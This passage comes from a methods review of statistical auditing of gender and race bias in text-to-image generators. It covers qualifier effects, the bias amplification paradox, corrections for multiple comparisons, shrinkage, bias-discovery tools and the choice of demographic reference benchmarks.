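| SDXL, paramedic | 82% | 72% | 20% |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large, paramedic | 79% | 94% | 21% |
| HiDream-I1-dev, hospital director | 72% | 25% | 15% |
| FLUX.1-dev, hospital director | 20% | 41% | 2% |
| FLUX.1-dev, surgeon | 17% | 67% | 5% |
| HunyuanImage 2.1, surgeon | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen-Image, surgeon | 100% | 100% | 100% |
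| All six models, nurse | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Average of all 30 model-job pairs | 67.9% | 69.0% | 50.4% |

(The 94% for Stable Diffusion 3.5 is uncertain, because the published counts for that prompt are 94 men and 16 women in 100 images.)

The average effect of "corporate" is about one percentage point, but some individual effects are much larger. The word raised the share of men among FLUX's surgeons by 50 points. Among hospital directors, it raised the share of men in FLUX's images but lowered it by 47 points in HiDream's. With 100 images per prompt, the 50- and 47-point changes each have a margin of error of roughly 12 points, so chance is not a plausible explanation for them, but another wording could give different results.

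Vandewiele and colleagues conclude that "corporate" tends to be associated with men. The share of men is on average about 19 points higher with "corporate" than with "beautiful". Compared with no qualifier, however, "corporate" raised the share of men in only seven of the 30 model-job pairs, lowered it in ten and left it unchanged in 13. Ten pairs already showed only men without a qualifier, which partly explains why so few rose. It doesn't explain why "corporate" lowered SDXL's share of men in all four jobs other than nurse.

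The average for "beautiful" is more informative. The word never raised the share of men, and lowered it by 17.5 points on average. But the reductions ranged from zero to 62 points, so the average shows the direction of the effect and is a poor estimate of its size for a particular job and model.

A single average effect is misleading when the separate effects have opposite signs or very different sizes. It can still measure the net change over a stated mix of prompts and generators. In the hospital study, the average would be useful to someone who sends equal numbers of prompts to all six models and asks for nurses as often as surgeons, but the separate effects are more useful to almost everyone else.

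Significance tests on a pooled effect can miss demographic gaps. According to the study of salary recommendations, demographic effects can change direction between occupations, which makes the pooled effect look weaker even when the gaps are large. Averaging over several outcomes can also hide changes. When Kolli and colleagues put people in unrelated settings, they found almost no average change in how concentrated camera labels were (−0.003), but concentration rose by 0.120 for framing and fell by 0.154 for depth of field.

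Whether two features interact also depends on the scale used, such as odds ratios or percentage points. In the engineer and nurse rows of the odds-ratio table, the feature has the same odds ratio in both jobs but adds 20.8 points for nurses and 7.3 for engineers. Shares near 0% or 100% leave little room for a change in points. This may partly explain why Gupta and Brown found historically female occupations consistently more sensitive to the template than historically male ones. The male occupations were mostly close to 100% men, where chance variation is also smaller.

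Estimating how much a word's effect differs between two jobs (an interaction) takes about four times as many images as estimating its average effect across both jobs with the same margin of error. An auditor who expects the effect to vary should plan for the larger sample before generating the images.

### The bias amplification paradox

Confounding can also affect comparisons between generated images and training data. A generator amplifies bias if its output is more skewed than its training images. This seems odd for a system trained to reproduce those images. *The Bias Amplification Paradox in Text-to-Image Generation* (Seshadri, Singh and Elazar, 2023) examined whether Stable Diffusion 1.4, a 2022 model, really amplified bias.

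For each of 62 occupations, they generated 500 images from each of four prompts and compared them with training images whose captions mentioned the occupation. Amplification was

|women's share in generated images − 50| − |women's share in training images − 50|,

with shares in percent. They left out occupations that leaned towards different genders in the two sets.

Women made up 25% of the engineers in the training images and 10% of those in the generated images. But many training captions stated the person's gender, while the prompts did not. Women made up 40% of the engineers whose captions mentioned gender and 10% of those whose captions didn't, the same share as in the generated images. People often mention gender when it is unexpected. For example, 68% of the captions for female mechanics mentioned gender, compared with 30% for male mechanics.

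The captions differed from the prompts in other ways. For example, captions with the word "president" often referred to company presidents, while the generator mostly drew heads of state. Seshadri and colleagues therefore chose the captions worded most like the prompts, and finally used the captions themselves as prompts.

| Comparison | Average amplification |
|---|---|
| All captions that mention the occupation | 12.57 points |
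| Only captions without gender words | 8.66 points |
| Captions closest to the prompts | 6.76 points |
| Closest captions without gender words | 4.35 points |
| Captions used as prompts | 0.68 points |

About a third of the apparent amplification remained after the best matching of captions to the original prompts, and about 5% remained when the captions and prompts were identical. The 5% figure is low partly because many captions included gender words, which the generator followed in 98.4% of cases. For captions without gender words, amplification was 2.05 points. The amplification left after matching also varied by prompt, from 1.11 points for "A photo of the face of" to 8.72 points for "A portrait photo of".

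These results concern the cause of the skew, but users who asked for an engineer still got a woman only about 10% of the time. It is easy to confuse the cause of the skew with the skew in the output. Smith and colleagues, for example, use the fall from 25% to 10% as an example of amplification, while the original paper uses the same figures to show how an unmatched comparison can mislead.

Later work shows that amplification can occur without mismatched captions. *How I Met Your Bias* tested small generators trained on images with known biases, such as digits that usually had a particular background colour. These models used the same class labels in training and generation, so there could be no mismatch between captions and prompts. They still amplified the bias when the guidance scale, which controls how strongly the label or prompt influences the image, was high. At low guidance and with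 few denoising steps, the same models reduced the bias. In Stable Diffusion 2.1, changing only the number of steps moved the share of men among generated lawyers from 94.9% to 98.7%. An estimate of amplification therefore applies to particular generation settings as well as to particular prompts.

Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues (2025), in *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M*, studied the link between training data and output on a much larger scale. They labelled the people in a public dataset of about 400 million captioned images and, for thousands of words, compared the gender shares in the dataset with those in images from Stable Diffusion 1.1 and 1.4. A straight line fitted to the dataset's shares explained about 64% of the variation in the generators' shares. They suggest that indirect associations in the data, nonlinear effects or amplification could explain the rest.

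That percentage doesn't measure amplification. If a generator doubled every deviation from an even split, a straight line would still explain 100% of the variation, because the data would perfectly predict the output. The line's slope and position would show the doubling, but only if the captions and prompts were comparable.

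## Comparing many prompt features at once

Audits often test dozens of adjectives, occupations or settings and then report the ones with the largest gaps. Even if the auditor has dealt with confounding, a long list will contain some large gaps that arose by chance, and these are among the most likely to attract attention.

### A hundred features with no effect

Suppose 100 prompt features have no effect on perceived gender. For each feature, the auditor generates 50 independent images and compares the share of men among them with a marginal share of 50%, known precisely from a much larger sample. The standard error of each Cohen's h is 1/√50, or 0.14, so a feature reaches p = 0.05 if its h is beyond ±0.28. About five of the 100 features will pass this threshold by chance. If the tests are independent, the chance of at least one false positive is 1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰, or 99.4%.

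Ranking the features by effect size instead of p-value doesn't avoid the problem. The largest absolute h will be near 0.39, which corresponds to 69% men compared with the marginal 50%. About 16 features will have an absolute h above 0.2, the conventional threshold for a small effect.

With 1,000 images per feature, the largest h will fall to near 0.09, or about 54% men. There will still be about five false positives, because the significance threshold shrinks along with the chance variation.

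### Three corrections on one list

The table shows ten p-values in order, with the limit that each of three corrections sets for every rank.

| Rank | p-value | Bonferroni limit | Holm limit | Benjamini–Hochberg limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0004 | 0.005 | 0.0050 | 0.005 |
| 2 | 0.003 | 0.005 | 0.0056 | 0.010 |
| 3 | 0.006 | 0.005 | 0.0063 | 0.015 |
| 4 | 0.011 | 0.005 | 0.0071 | 0.020 |
| 5 | 0.026 | 0.005 | 0.0083 | 0.025 |
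| 6 | 0.029 | 0.005 | 0.0100 | 0.030 |
| 7 | 0.042 | 0.005 | 0.0125 | 0.035 |
| 8 | 0.12 | 0.005 | 0.0167 | 0.040 |
| 9 | 0.35 | 0.005 | 0.0250 | 0.045 |
| 10 | 0.74 | 0.005 | 0.0500 | 0.050 |
| Significant | 7 without correction | 2 | 3 | 6 |

The Bonferroni correction divides 0.05 by the number of tests and uses the result as the threshold for every p-value. Here the threshold is 0.005, and two features are significant. The correction keeps the family-wise error rate, the chance of at least one false positive, at or below 5%, however the tests are related.

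Holm's method gives the same guarantee and finds at least as many effects. The auditor compares the smallest p-value with 0.05 ÷ 10, the next with 0.05 ÷ 9, the third with 0.05 ÷ 8, and so on, stopping at the first p-value above its threshold. The third p-value is below its threshold (0.006 against 0.0063) and the fourth is above, so three features are significant.

The Benjamini–Hochberg method controls the false discovery rate, the expected share of false positives among the significant results. It finds the largest rank r for which

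p-value at rank r ≤ (r ÷ number of tests) × 0.05,

and declares that feature and every feature above it significant. The sixth p-value is below its limit, so six features pass. They include the fifth, although 0.026 is above its own limit of 0.025. The guarantee holds for independent tests and for tests with a certain kind of positive dependence, as *A Statistical Framework for Training Data Auditing of Large Language Models* (2026) notes.

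An audit that controls the false discovery rate at 5% and declares 40 features significant could include about two false positives on average. That may be acceptable for a list of candidates to investigate, but an auditor who plans to name individual features as stereotyped has more reason to use Holm or Bonferroni.

*Outcome-wide longitudinal designs for causal inference* (VanderWeele, Mathur and Chen, 2018) points out that if J features pass a test that controls the family-wise error rate at 5%, the auditor can say that at least J features have real effects, not just that at least one does, and will be wrong at most 5% of the time. Bonferroni also limits the average number of false positives to 0.05 per audit. Holm doesn't, so in the rare audits where it produces a false positive, it may produce many.

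### Which comparisons to count

A correction depends on the number of tests, so the auditor has to decide which comparisons to correct together. Gupta and Brown applied Benjamini–Hochberg to ten tests, six of which compared pairs of Stable Diffusion versions. Nine were significant, and all nine remained so after the correction. They also show the share of men for 80 combinations of occupation and version, and name the five in which women fall furthest below their share of the workforce. The correction didn't cover these 80 comparisons.

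The five named cases would remain significant after any reasonable correction for chance variation in the images. Their gaps are between 57 and 62 percentage points, and a Bonferroni correction for 80 comparisons would widen the margin of error only from about 10 points to 17. The correction matters more for moderate results. Stable Diffusion 1.5 drew 35 of 100 nurses as men, which gives p = 0.0035 against an even split. Multiplying this p-value by 80, which is equivalent to dividing the threshold by 80, gives 0.28, which is no longer significant.

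The same result would easily pass Benjamini–Hochberg, because at least 20 of the other combinations, such as programmers and firefighters, are much more lopsided and raise the p-value threshold for weaker results. Adding obvious stereotypes to an audit therefore makes it easier for doubtful results to pass.

A sensible rule is to count every comparison that could have been reported as a finding, including those the auditor calculated but left out. Testing 20 occupations on four generators for six race labels makes 480 comparisons, even if the report discusses only three. VanderWeele and colleagues recommend publishing the uncorrected p-values with the number of tests and the Bonferroni threshold, so that readers can apply their own standard. They also observe that researchers who split their results across several papers usually avoid any correction, though the evidence is the same.

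Checking the results repeatedly while generating images also adds comparisons. An auditor who tests after each of five equal batches and stops at the first p-value below 0.05 has about a 14% chance of a false positive for a single feature. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues, 2026) avoided this problem in an audit of language models by using much stricter thresholds for the early batches. Stopping early under these thresholds and abandoning unpromising features saved about a third of the queries.

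### The winner's curse and shrinkage

The largest estimates in a list tend to overstate the true effects, because a feature is more likely to rank near the top if chance raised its estimate. This tendency, called the winner's curse, inflates estimates for features with real effects as well as for false positives.

Shrinkage corrects for it by moving each estimate towards the average. Suppose that the true effects of the features follow a bell curve centred on zero with standard deviation τ. The best estimate for a feature with n independent images is then

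shrunken h = observed h × τ² ÷ (τ² + 1/n).

If τ is 0.2 and n is 50, then τ² is 0.04 and the sampling variance 1/n is 0.02. Two thirds of the variance in observed h therefore comes from real differences between features, so an observed h of 0.60 shrinks to an estimate of 0.40, with plausible true values from about 0.17 to 0.63. The highest observed h among 100 such features would typically be about 0.61, so 0.60 is ordinary for the top feature.

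| Images per feature | Observed h | Shrunken h |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.60 | 0.27 |
| 50 | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| 200 | 0.60 | 0.53 |
| 1,000 | 0.60 | 0.59 |

The auditor can estimate τ² by subtracting 1/n from the variance of the observed h values. In the example with no real effects, that variance would be about 0.02, or roughly 1/n, so the estimate of τ² would be about zero and every estimated effect would shrink to roughly zero.

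The formula shrinks large effects too much if most features have no effect and a few have very large ones, because a bell curve then describes the effects poorly. It shrinks estimates too little if the images for a feature come from only a few prompts, because the sampling variance is then larger than 1/n.

### Uncertain and unfair rankings

Ranking features by effect size can hide how uncertain their order is. Suppose the top two features have observed h values of 0.60 and 0.45, each estimated from 50 images. The difference is 0.15, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.24 to 0.54. Under the same assumptions as the shrinkage example, there is a 27% chance that the second feature has the larger true effect.

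The auditor can show this uncertainty by resampling the prompts many times, ranking the features in each resample, and reporting each feature's range of ranks. A feature listed first in the published ranking might rank anywhere from first to fourteenth across the resamples. Grouping features with similar effects is often more honest than ranking them individually.

When sample sizes differ, ranking features by absolute h is not only uncertain but also favors features with few images. Suppose 50 features have 20 images each, another 50 have 500 each, and none has any effect. The largest absolute h will be about 0.56 in the first group and 0.11 in the second, and around 30 of the features with small samples will rank above every feature with a large one. Ranking by p-value favors features with many images instead. For example, an h of 0.1 from 2,000 images has a smaller p-value than an h of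 0.5 from 50. Shrinkage helps because it reduces estimates from small samples more. An h of 0.60 from 20 images shrinks to 0.27, while an h of 0.45 from 200 images shrinks to 0.40, so the second ranks higher.

Weights and baseline shares can also distort the ranking. Gaps to the marginal are smaller for features that appear in many prompts. If the marginal is 90% men, a feature can raise the share of men by at most 10 points (h = 0.64) but can lower it by up to 90 points (h = 2.50). Features that produce more women will therefore tend to top the list, even if the generator's main problem is that it draws men for nearly every prompt. Ranking features separately for each direction, with both shares listed beside each feature, makes this easier to see.

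### Overlapping features and small cells

Prompt features often overlap. If "confident", "assertive" and "self-assured" tend to appear in the same prompts, a chance excess of men in the images from those prompts can make all three significant. If all 100 features were identical, the chance of any false positive would be 5%, instead of 99.4% for independent features, but a false positive on one would mean a false positive on all 100. The average number of false positives would be five in both cases.

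Bonferroni remains valid for overlapping features but is stricter than necessary. A permutation test can take the overlap into account:

1. Shuffle the gender labels at random among the images, keeping each image's prompt features unchanged.
2. Recalculate h for every feature and record the largest absolute value.
3. Repeat this several thousand times.
4. Call a feature significant if its real h exceeds 95% of the recorded maximums.

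If prompts have several images, the shuffling should keep each prompt's labels together. If sample sizes differ between features, the auditor should first divide each h by its standard error. VanderWeele and colleagues recommend a related resampling method by Romano and Wolf.

Closely related features also make the number of distinct findings look larger than it is. In their audit of hiring decisions, Arcuschin and colleagues reported six versions of gender, some of which changed pronouns and others names or job titles. They reasonably kept all six because the versions might capture slightly different effects, but a reader shouldn't count them as six separate biases.

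Combining features divides the images into many small groups. With 20 occupations, five adjectives and four settings, there are 400 combinations, and 8,000 images leave only 20 for each. Even if every combination were equally likely to produce a man or a woman, about one of the 400 would show at least 17 people of the same gender by chance.

The same problem affects intersectional findings, which concern combinations such as gender and region. *TIBET* (Chinchure, Shukla and colleagues, 2023) reports a higher ratio of men to women in images of pharmacists in Asia and Africa than in images of pharmacists in general, and a lower ratio for Europe. With 48 images per prompt, the difference between two prompts has a margin of error of about 20 percentage points when the gender split is near even. Such a result is a reason to generate more images of pharmacists in those regions. If that isn't possible,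 the auditor can shrink the estimate for each combination towards the value that its separate features predict.

### Choosing features after seeing the images

An auditor who browses the images may notice that all the librarians in cardigans are women and decide to test that pattern. No correction can properly account for this, because nobody knows how many other patterns the auditor would have noticed if the images had contained them.

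Choosing cases by their results can also bias a comparison between generators. Gupta and Brown tested GPT-image-1 on five occupations, which they describe as the most stereotyped ones in the completed Stable Diffusion results. Occupations at one generator's extreme will tend to be less extreme on another, even if both are equally skewed overall. A construction worker who is a man in 99% of Stable Diffusion's images leaves almost no room for a higher share. The selection could therefore make GPT-image-1 look less biased than it is. (The five don't quite match the description, since nurses were closer to an even split than engineers or scientists were.)

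Arcuschin and colleagues kept the choice of features separate from the results. A language model proposed features after reading only 30 of the inputs, without seeing the audited models' answers. The researchers then tested each proposed feature on 766 to 2,500 inputs. Someone auditing an image generator can do the same by listing the features before generating any images.

### Screening, then testing on new images

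An auditor can screen many features on one set of images, pick the leading ones, and estimate their effects again on a completely new set. Most fields lack this remedy, but it is practical with image generators because new images cost little and take minutes to produce.

Suppose an auditor can generate 10,000 images to test 100 features, of which one has a true h of 0.3 and the rest have no effect. The auditor could generate 100 images per feature and apply a Bonferroni correction for 100 tests. Alternatively, the auditor could screen all the features with 50 images each, then generate 5,000 new images for the leading features and correct only for the tests on those features.

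| Design | Smallest significant h | Chance of finding the real effect |
|---|---|---|
| 100 images for each of 100 features | 0.35 | 32% |
| Screen all, then 500 new images for each of the top 10 | 0.13 | 68% |
| Screen all, then 250 new images for each of the top 20 | 0.19 | 77% |

The two-stage designs do better because they don't use thousands of images to test features that already look unpromising. They can still miss a real effect that happened to look small in the screening, which is the main reason keeping 20 features works better here than keeping ten.

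The final estimate should use only the new images, because combining them with the screening images would bring back part of the winner's curse. The winner's curse can be considerable, as Dai and colleagues found when they retested their selected scenes on new seeds.

New seeds only retest the same prompts, so the second stage also needs new paraphrases. If "ambitious" produced more men in "a portrait of an ambitious person", the auditor might try "an ambitious colleague at work" and "someone known for their ambition". The auditor should write the paraphrases before looking at any new images and keep the model version and settings the same.

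### When large samples make correction less important

VanderWeele and colleagues argue that correcting for multiple testing often makes little practical difference in large studies. In one of their examples, with 24 outcomes and about 3,900 people, an effect had to exceed 0.061 to be significant without correction and 0.095 with Bonferroni. With 10,000 people, the thresholds would be 0.038 and 0.060. The correction changes the significance only of effects between the two thresholds, which may be too small to matter.

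The same reasoning applies to an audit of 100 features:

| Independent images per feature | Significant h without correction | Significant h with Bonferroni |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.28 | 0.49 |
| 1,000 | 0.06 | 0.11 |
| 10,000 | 0.02 | 0.03 |

With 1,000 images and a marginal of 50%, the correction affects only features with roughly 53% to 55% men. For most purposes, it is more useful to ask which gaps are large enough to matter. For example, the auditor can choose a minimum gap in advance, such as ten percentage points, and report the features whose confidence intervals lie entirely beyond it. With many features, these intervals still need a correction. For 100 features, the margin becomes 3.48 standard errors instead of 1.96.

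The argument depends on the effective sample size. If 1,000 images come from five templates, they may provide only as much information as 48 independent images. The thresholds are then close to those in the first row, and the correction matters a lot. VanderWeele and colleagues also warn that the penalty can be severe in smaller studies or with many more outcomes.

Neither large samples nor corrections for multiple tests remove systematic labelling errors.

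### A study of 3,217 prompts

In their study of everyday scenes, Girrbach and colleagues compared far more prompts than most audits do. They took activities from a survey of American workers, places from a database of scenes, objects from the dictionary database WordNet, and occupations from American labour statistics. They combined each item with the five neutral openings and generated 40 images per combination on each of five open models (two versions of Flux and three of Stable Diffusion), for a total of 3,217,000 images.

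To summarise the results, they converted the prompts into embeddings, grouped similar ones with a clustering algorithm, and had a language model name each cluster. The table gives the average share of women across the five models.

| Prompt group | Prompts | Clusters | Among the highest | Among the lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activities | 1,405 | 165 | Baby care 88%, crafting 85% | Football 2%, mowing 3% |
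| Places | 737 | 91 | School 68%, childcare 60% | Cars 7%, baseball 7% |
| Objects | 500 | 62 | Intimate wear 83%, jewellery 77% | Metal objects 21%, vehicles 26% |
| Occupations | 575 | 76 | Nursing 96%, veterinary jobs 90% | Installers 0%, construction 1% |

The models drew more men overall, and their rankings of the prompts were highly correlated. Within the household, women made up 68% of the people doing laundry and 66% of those washing dishes, but 5% of those working outside. Women made up 24% of the people in a cluster of money-related activities.

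Software located the people in each image, and a vision-language model then labelled each person's gender from a cropped picture, which reduced the influence of the background. The model's labels matched human labels on 228 of 229 separate images. The researchers removed images that didn't show a single clear gender, which left 2,293,295 images, or 71%. For each image generator, they also dropped any prompt with fewer than 100 usable images out of 200. For Flux, this removed 256 activities and 105 objects but only one occupation. The rankings therefore exclude any strong stereotypes among the dropped prompts. Scenes that often show men and women together were especially likely to be dropped.

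The study reports no significance tests or corrections for multiple comparisons. Its error bars show the standard deviation across the prompts in each cluster, which measures how much the prompts differ, not how precisely the study estimated their average. If nine prompts in a cluster had a standard deviation of 15 points, the standard error of their average would be five points.

The lack of tests hardly matters for the most extreme clusters. Each prompt has at least 100 images per model, so chance cannot plausibly turn an even split into 2% or 96%. The exact order of the clusters is much less certain, since birthday activities, shopping and yoga-related activities all averaged about 83% women, volunteering 82% and pet activities 81%. Clusters could also contain as few as three prompts, and an average over a few prompts is more likely to fall at the top or bottom of a list.

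The grouping also affects the findings. One of the activity clusters with the lowest share of women concerned parents and sons, so the prompts already mentioned a male person. A cluster about rubbish and cleaning averaged 42% women, but it combined prompts about spring cleaning, which produced mostly women, with prompts about rubbish, which produced mostly men. The household analysis depended on which language model was used to identify chores. The four candidates classified between 105 and 205 activities as chores, and the researchers used the one that classified the fewest, which they also judged the most precise.

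A more detailed analysis of shops included every place where at least one of the five models drew 60% women or more. Using the highest of five results makes it easier for a place to qualify by chance. If the true share were 50% on every model, and each model produced the minimum of 100 usable images, a place would have about a 13% chance of inclusion. Nine of the 14 selected places concerned fashion, beauty or luxury. That pattern is probably real, but new images of these places would give better estimates of their individual shares.

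### Tools that search for biases

Some tools look for biases that the auditor hasn't thought of. *OpenBias* (2024) has a language model read image captions and propose biases, such as the age of a person or the colour of a car. It then generates images from the captions, has a vision-language model answer a question about each image, and ranks the biases by how unevenly the answers are distributed.

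TIBET starts from a single prompt. For "a philosopher", a language model proposes categories of bias, such as gender and culture, and writes alternative prompts for each, such as one for a Native American philosopher. The tool generates 48 images from every prompt, has a vision-language model describe them, and compares how often each concept appears. The similarity between two sets of images is

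sum of the smaller frequency of each concept ÷ sum of the larger frequency of each concept,

which is 1 if the frequencies match exactly. If the original images are much more similar to one alternative than to the others, the tool gives that category a high bias score. The score is the average distance of the similarities from their mean, rescaled to run from 0 to 1. With similarities of 0.6 to the male version and 0.4 to the female version, the average distance is 0.1. The largest possible value for two alternatives is 0.5, so the score is 0.2.

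Neither tool includes a significance test or a correction for the number of biases it examines. TIBET's score can't be negative, so random differences between small sets of images push it above zero even when there is no bias. An auditor could estimate how large these chance scores are by shuffling the images among the alternative prompts and recalculating the score.

Chinchure and colleagues checked the tool against human judgement. People agreed with 90% of the categories that the language model proposed. The model proposed 54% of the categories that people chose, or 87% when only societal biases were counted. But people were asked whether a category might be relevant to the prompt, so the 90% doesn't mean that 90% of the measured biases were real. In a separate test, the bias scores had a correlation of 0.51 with people's ratings of the images.

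Later tools extend the search. *GradBias* (D’Incà, Peruzzo and colleagues, 2024) studies the influence of individual words in the prompt, and *RAIGen* (2026) looks for attributes that a generator has learned but rarely shows. *MineTheGap* (2025) searches for prompts that reveal biases, and reports biased captions that OpenBias missed because its vision-language model couldn't answer the relevant questions. *AutoDebias* (2025) detected biases with 91.6% accuracy in its own test, compared with 31.1% for OpenBias. Annotators had removed ambiguous images from that test, so these figures don't show how often either tool would mistake a chance difference for a bias.

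In *Reliable Behavior Discovery via False Discovery Rate Control*, Madras, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured how often such mistakes occur when language models search for patterns in the output of other models, including image generators. Without error control, the search methods they tested had false discovery rates between 0.4 and 0.95. They reduced the rate to about 0.1, their target, by using half of the queries to search and the other half to test the candidates.

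The final step used e-values, a measure of evidence that averages at most 1 when there is no effect and grows as the evidence gets stronger. One way to calculate an e-value from a p-value is 0.5 ÷ √p. The e-value version of Benjamini–Hochberg declares the k strongest results significant if

k × (the kth largest e-value) ÷ (number of tests) ≥ 1 ÷ (target false discovery rate),

using the largest k that satisfies this. Unlike the standard guarantee, this one holds however the tests depend on one another, which suits a search that may propose many overlapping features. But it demands much stronger evidence. In the list of ten p-values above, the smallest is 0.0004, which gives an e-value of 25. It would need 200 to pass alone at a rate of 0.05, and none of the ten features would be significant in this basic version. Madras and colleagues used a more powerful variant, which still reduced the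 number of true discoveries by 36% on average.

Their method, DISCO, recovers some of this loss. It tests each candidate in batches and multiplies the e-values from successive batches, so it can use more queries on promising candidates. At the end, it corrects for the number of candidates it actually tested instead of a maximum fixed in advance. To keep the guarantee valid, DISCO gives the search only a rough measure of the strength of evidence for each candidate, and stops testing a candidate once the evidence or the number of batches reaches a preset limit. In their experiments, DISCO made more true discoveries than the other methods with the same guarantee.

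Auditors can also check a procedure by including comparisons with no real effect. *The Null Is the Hard Part* (2026), an audit of whether image generators had memorised particular training images, held out a fifth of its control images and tested them as if they might have been memorised. None produced a false discovery. In a demographic audit, the auditor could randomly split the images from one prompt into two sets, treat them as if they came from prompts with different features, and see how often the procedure reports a difference.

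The memorisation audit also shows that the number of controls limits how small a p-value can be. With 300 controls, the smallest possible p-value is 1 ÷ 301, or 0.0033, but the first Benjamini–Hochberg threshold for the audit's 61 tests was 0.0008, so at least five images had to pass together for any to pass. Permutation tests have the same restriction. With 1,000 shuffles, the smallest possible p-value is about 0.001, so no feature could pass a Bonferroni correction for 100 tests, which has a threshold of 0.0005, however large its effect. Reaching that threshold would take at least 1,999 shuffles.

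## Judging an effect against a benchmark and reporting it

An auditor can measure a gap between two prompts without an outside standard. *Happy Young Women, Grumpy Old Men?*, an audit of emotion words, reports that eight generators drew men in about 58% of portraits of "a person" and 95% of portraits of "an angry person". To claim that the portraits of "a person" under-represent women, however, the auditor has to compare women's 42% share with a reference distribution, and the verdict can depend on which one the auditor picks.

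### Candidates for the reference distribution

Equal shares are the simplest benchmark. They need no outside data, so they work for prompts such as "a happy person", for which no statistics exist. They also avoid reproducing a profession's history of exclusion in pictures of its members. But the equal share depends on how many categories the auditor uses. Suppose 40% of the people a generator draws look white. That is 10 percentage points below an equal share if the auditor uses two categories, white and non-white, but about 23 points above it if the auditor uses six.

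Workforce and census figures are external, and anyone can check them. They suit users who want a realistic picture of a profession, and some evidence suggests that users do. Richter, Krügel and Uhl (2026), in *Users prefer generative AI to reflect real over idealized gender proportions*, asked 719 Americans to estimate the gender mix of six groups, including CEOs, nurses and thieves. Each participant then saw 11 pictures of ten people from one group, with zero to ten women, and judged which mix was appropriate. For all six groups, the average answer differed significantly from an even split, in the direction of the mix participants believed was real.

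Participants preferred their own estimate of reality, which may differ from the official figures. A picture of ten people also shows a proportion at a glance, while a user who asks for one CEO sees only one person. Richter and colleagues add that user preferences don't determine what is ethically appropriate.

Official figures have other drawbacks as a benchmark. They reflect past discrimination, and the auditor has to choose a country, a year and a population. Their racial categories may also not match the auditor's, because people usually report their own race in a census, while an auditor's labels record how a face looks to someone else. Some doctors who describe themselves as Hispanic would look white to a rater, so even the labels for photographs of the real workforce might not match the official shares. The auditor could check this by having the same raters label such photographs.

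Training data is the right benchmark for testing whether a generator amplifies the skew it learned from, but a poor standard for what the output should look like, since a generator that copied a badly skewed dataset would match it perfectly. Many developers also don't publish their training data.

The auditor can also set no target, report the shares, and compare prompts only with one another. This avoids an arbitrary standard, but it can't support a claim of under-representation or a decision about whether to release a product. Nizam and Davis (2026), in *Who Defines Fairness?*, propose that the user declare a target, which might be equal shares, national statistics or something else. Their system rewrites the prompt to aim for that target, and the audit measures the remaining distance as

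sum of (observed share − target share)².

If the target is one third each of light, medium and dark skin and the generator produces 60%, 30% and 10%, the distance is 0.127. Nizam and Davis calculate this distance only when the target is itself a set of skin tones, because statistics on race don't translate directly into skin tones. They tested the system on older generators, such as DALL-E 2 and Stable Diffusion 1.5. Declaring a target makes the user's choice visible, but users can still declare a biased one.

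Smith and colleagues found that researchers rarely justify the reference they use. They also warn that a generator can produce an even split between groups and still serve one group worse, for example by following prompts about women less accurately.

### How the reference can change the verdict

For *Unmasking bias in artificial intelligence*, Choi, Chung and Sun (2026) generated images of critical-care physicians in July and August 2024. Each of three generators produced 300 images from a prompt for adult care and 300 from a prompt for paediatric care. They compared the results with American attending physicians, who have finished their training, and with American trainee doctors.

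| Share of women | Adult critical care | Paediatric critical care |
|---|---|---|
| Attending physicians | 27.3% | 49.6% |
| Trainees | 34.7% | 65.2% |
| Midjourney 6.0 | 9.3% | 20.7% |
| Stable Diffusion 3.0 | 19.7% | 60.3% |
| DALL-E 3 | 78.3% | 77.3% |

The share of women in Stable Diffusion's images of paediatric care physicians is 10.7 percentage points higher than among attending physicians and 4.9 points lower than among trainees, although the second difference is not significant (p = 0.154). The prompt included the phrase "a physician specialising in critical care medicine", which could describe either group. Choi and colleagues planned to compare the images only with attending physicians and added the trainees later.

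The choice of benchmark also matters for race. In adult care, 43.3% of Midjourney's physicians looked non-white, which is close to the non-white share of attending physicians (45.6%) but well below that of trainees (55.7%, p = 0.005).

Other results hold with either reference. In both specialties, the share of women in Midjourney's images was smaller than in either group of doctors, and the share in DALL-E 3's images was larger. Both results also hold against an even split between women and men. An auditor who tries every reasonable reference and gets the same answer has a much stronger case than one who reports only the reference with the largest gap.

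The difference between the two specialties can be measured without a benchmark. Stable Diffusion drew women 41 percentage points more often for paediatric care than for adult care (95% confidence interval 34 to 48). The real gap is 22 points among attending physicians and 31 among trainees. According to the paper's summary, the generators drew more women in paediatrics, but DALL-E 3 drew one point fewer. Each specialty had only one prompt, so the generators' gaps were measured only for those two wordings.

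### Occupations, places and surnames

The audit by Mucher and colleagues used census figures as the reference for many kinds of prompt. It had 50 prompts about occupations, 50 about places and 50 about surnames, such as "a person from Baltimore", and generated 100 images for each on three generators. For every prompt, the team compared the racial mix of the images with the mix of real people in that job or place or with that name. They used the total variation distance,

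½ × sum of |observed share − reference share|,

which is the smallest share of images that would have to change category to match the reference. If a city is 60% Black, 30% white and 10% other, and the images are 20%, 70% and 10%, the distance is ½ × (0.4 + 0.4 + 0) = 0.4.

| Generator | Occupations | Places | Surnames | All prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flux Schnell | 0.330 | 0.299 | 0.302 | 0.310 |
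| Imagen 4 Fast | 0.313 | 0.325 | 0.299 | 0.312 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large Turbo | 0.420 | 0.412 | 0.523 | 0.452 |

Flux and Imagen are effectively tied. The published 95% intervals are only about 0.01 wide, but the distances for individual Flux prompts had a standard deviation of 0.17, so a new set of 150 similar prompts could shift the average by 0.03. The averages also describe an unusual mix of prompts, which use the jobs, places and names most common in each racial group.

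The distance from the census doesn't show which groups are underrepresented. Only 172 of Imagen's 15,000 images showed a Black person, and its share of Black people was below the census share for every prompt where the census share was above 5%. Stable Diffusion was the furthest from the census but produced the widest range of skin tones, and the darkest on average. Its high share of Asian people would also look less unusual compared with the world's population than with the US population.

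Mucher and colleagues argue that American public institutions face legal risks if they require AI companies to meet demographic targets. The Supreme Court called racial balancing "patently unconstitutional" in its 2023 decision on Harvard admissions. Requiring a company's images to show particular shares of each race could also count as compelled speech, which the government may impose only through a narrowly tailored rule that serves a compelling interest.

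They think an audit that publishes measurements beside census figures is legally safer. Courts have been more lenient towards factual disclosures about how a system works than towards rules that make companies judge the harm in their content. Courts and federal agencies also accept occupations, neighbourhoods and surnames as indirect evidence in discrimination cases.

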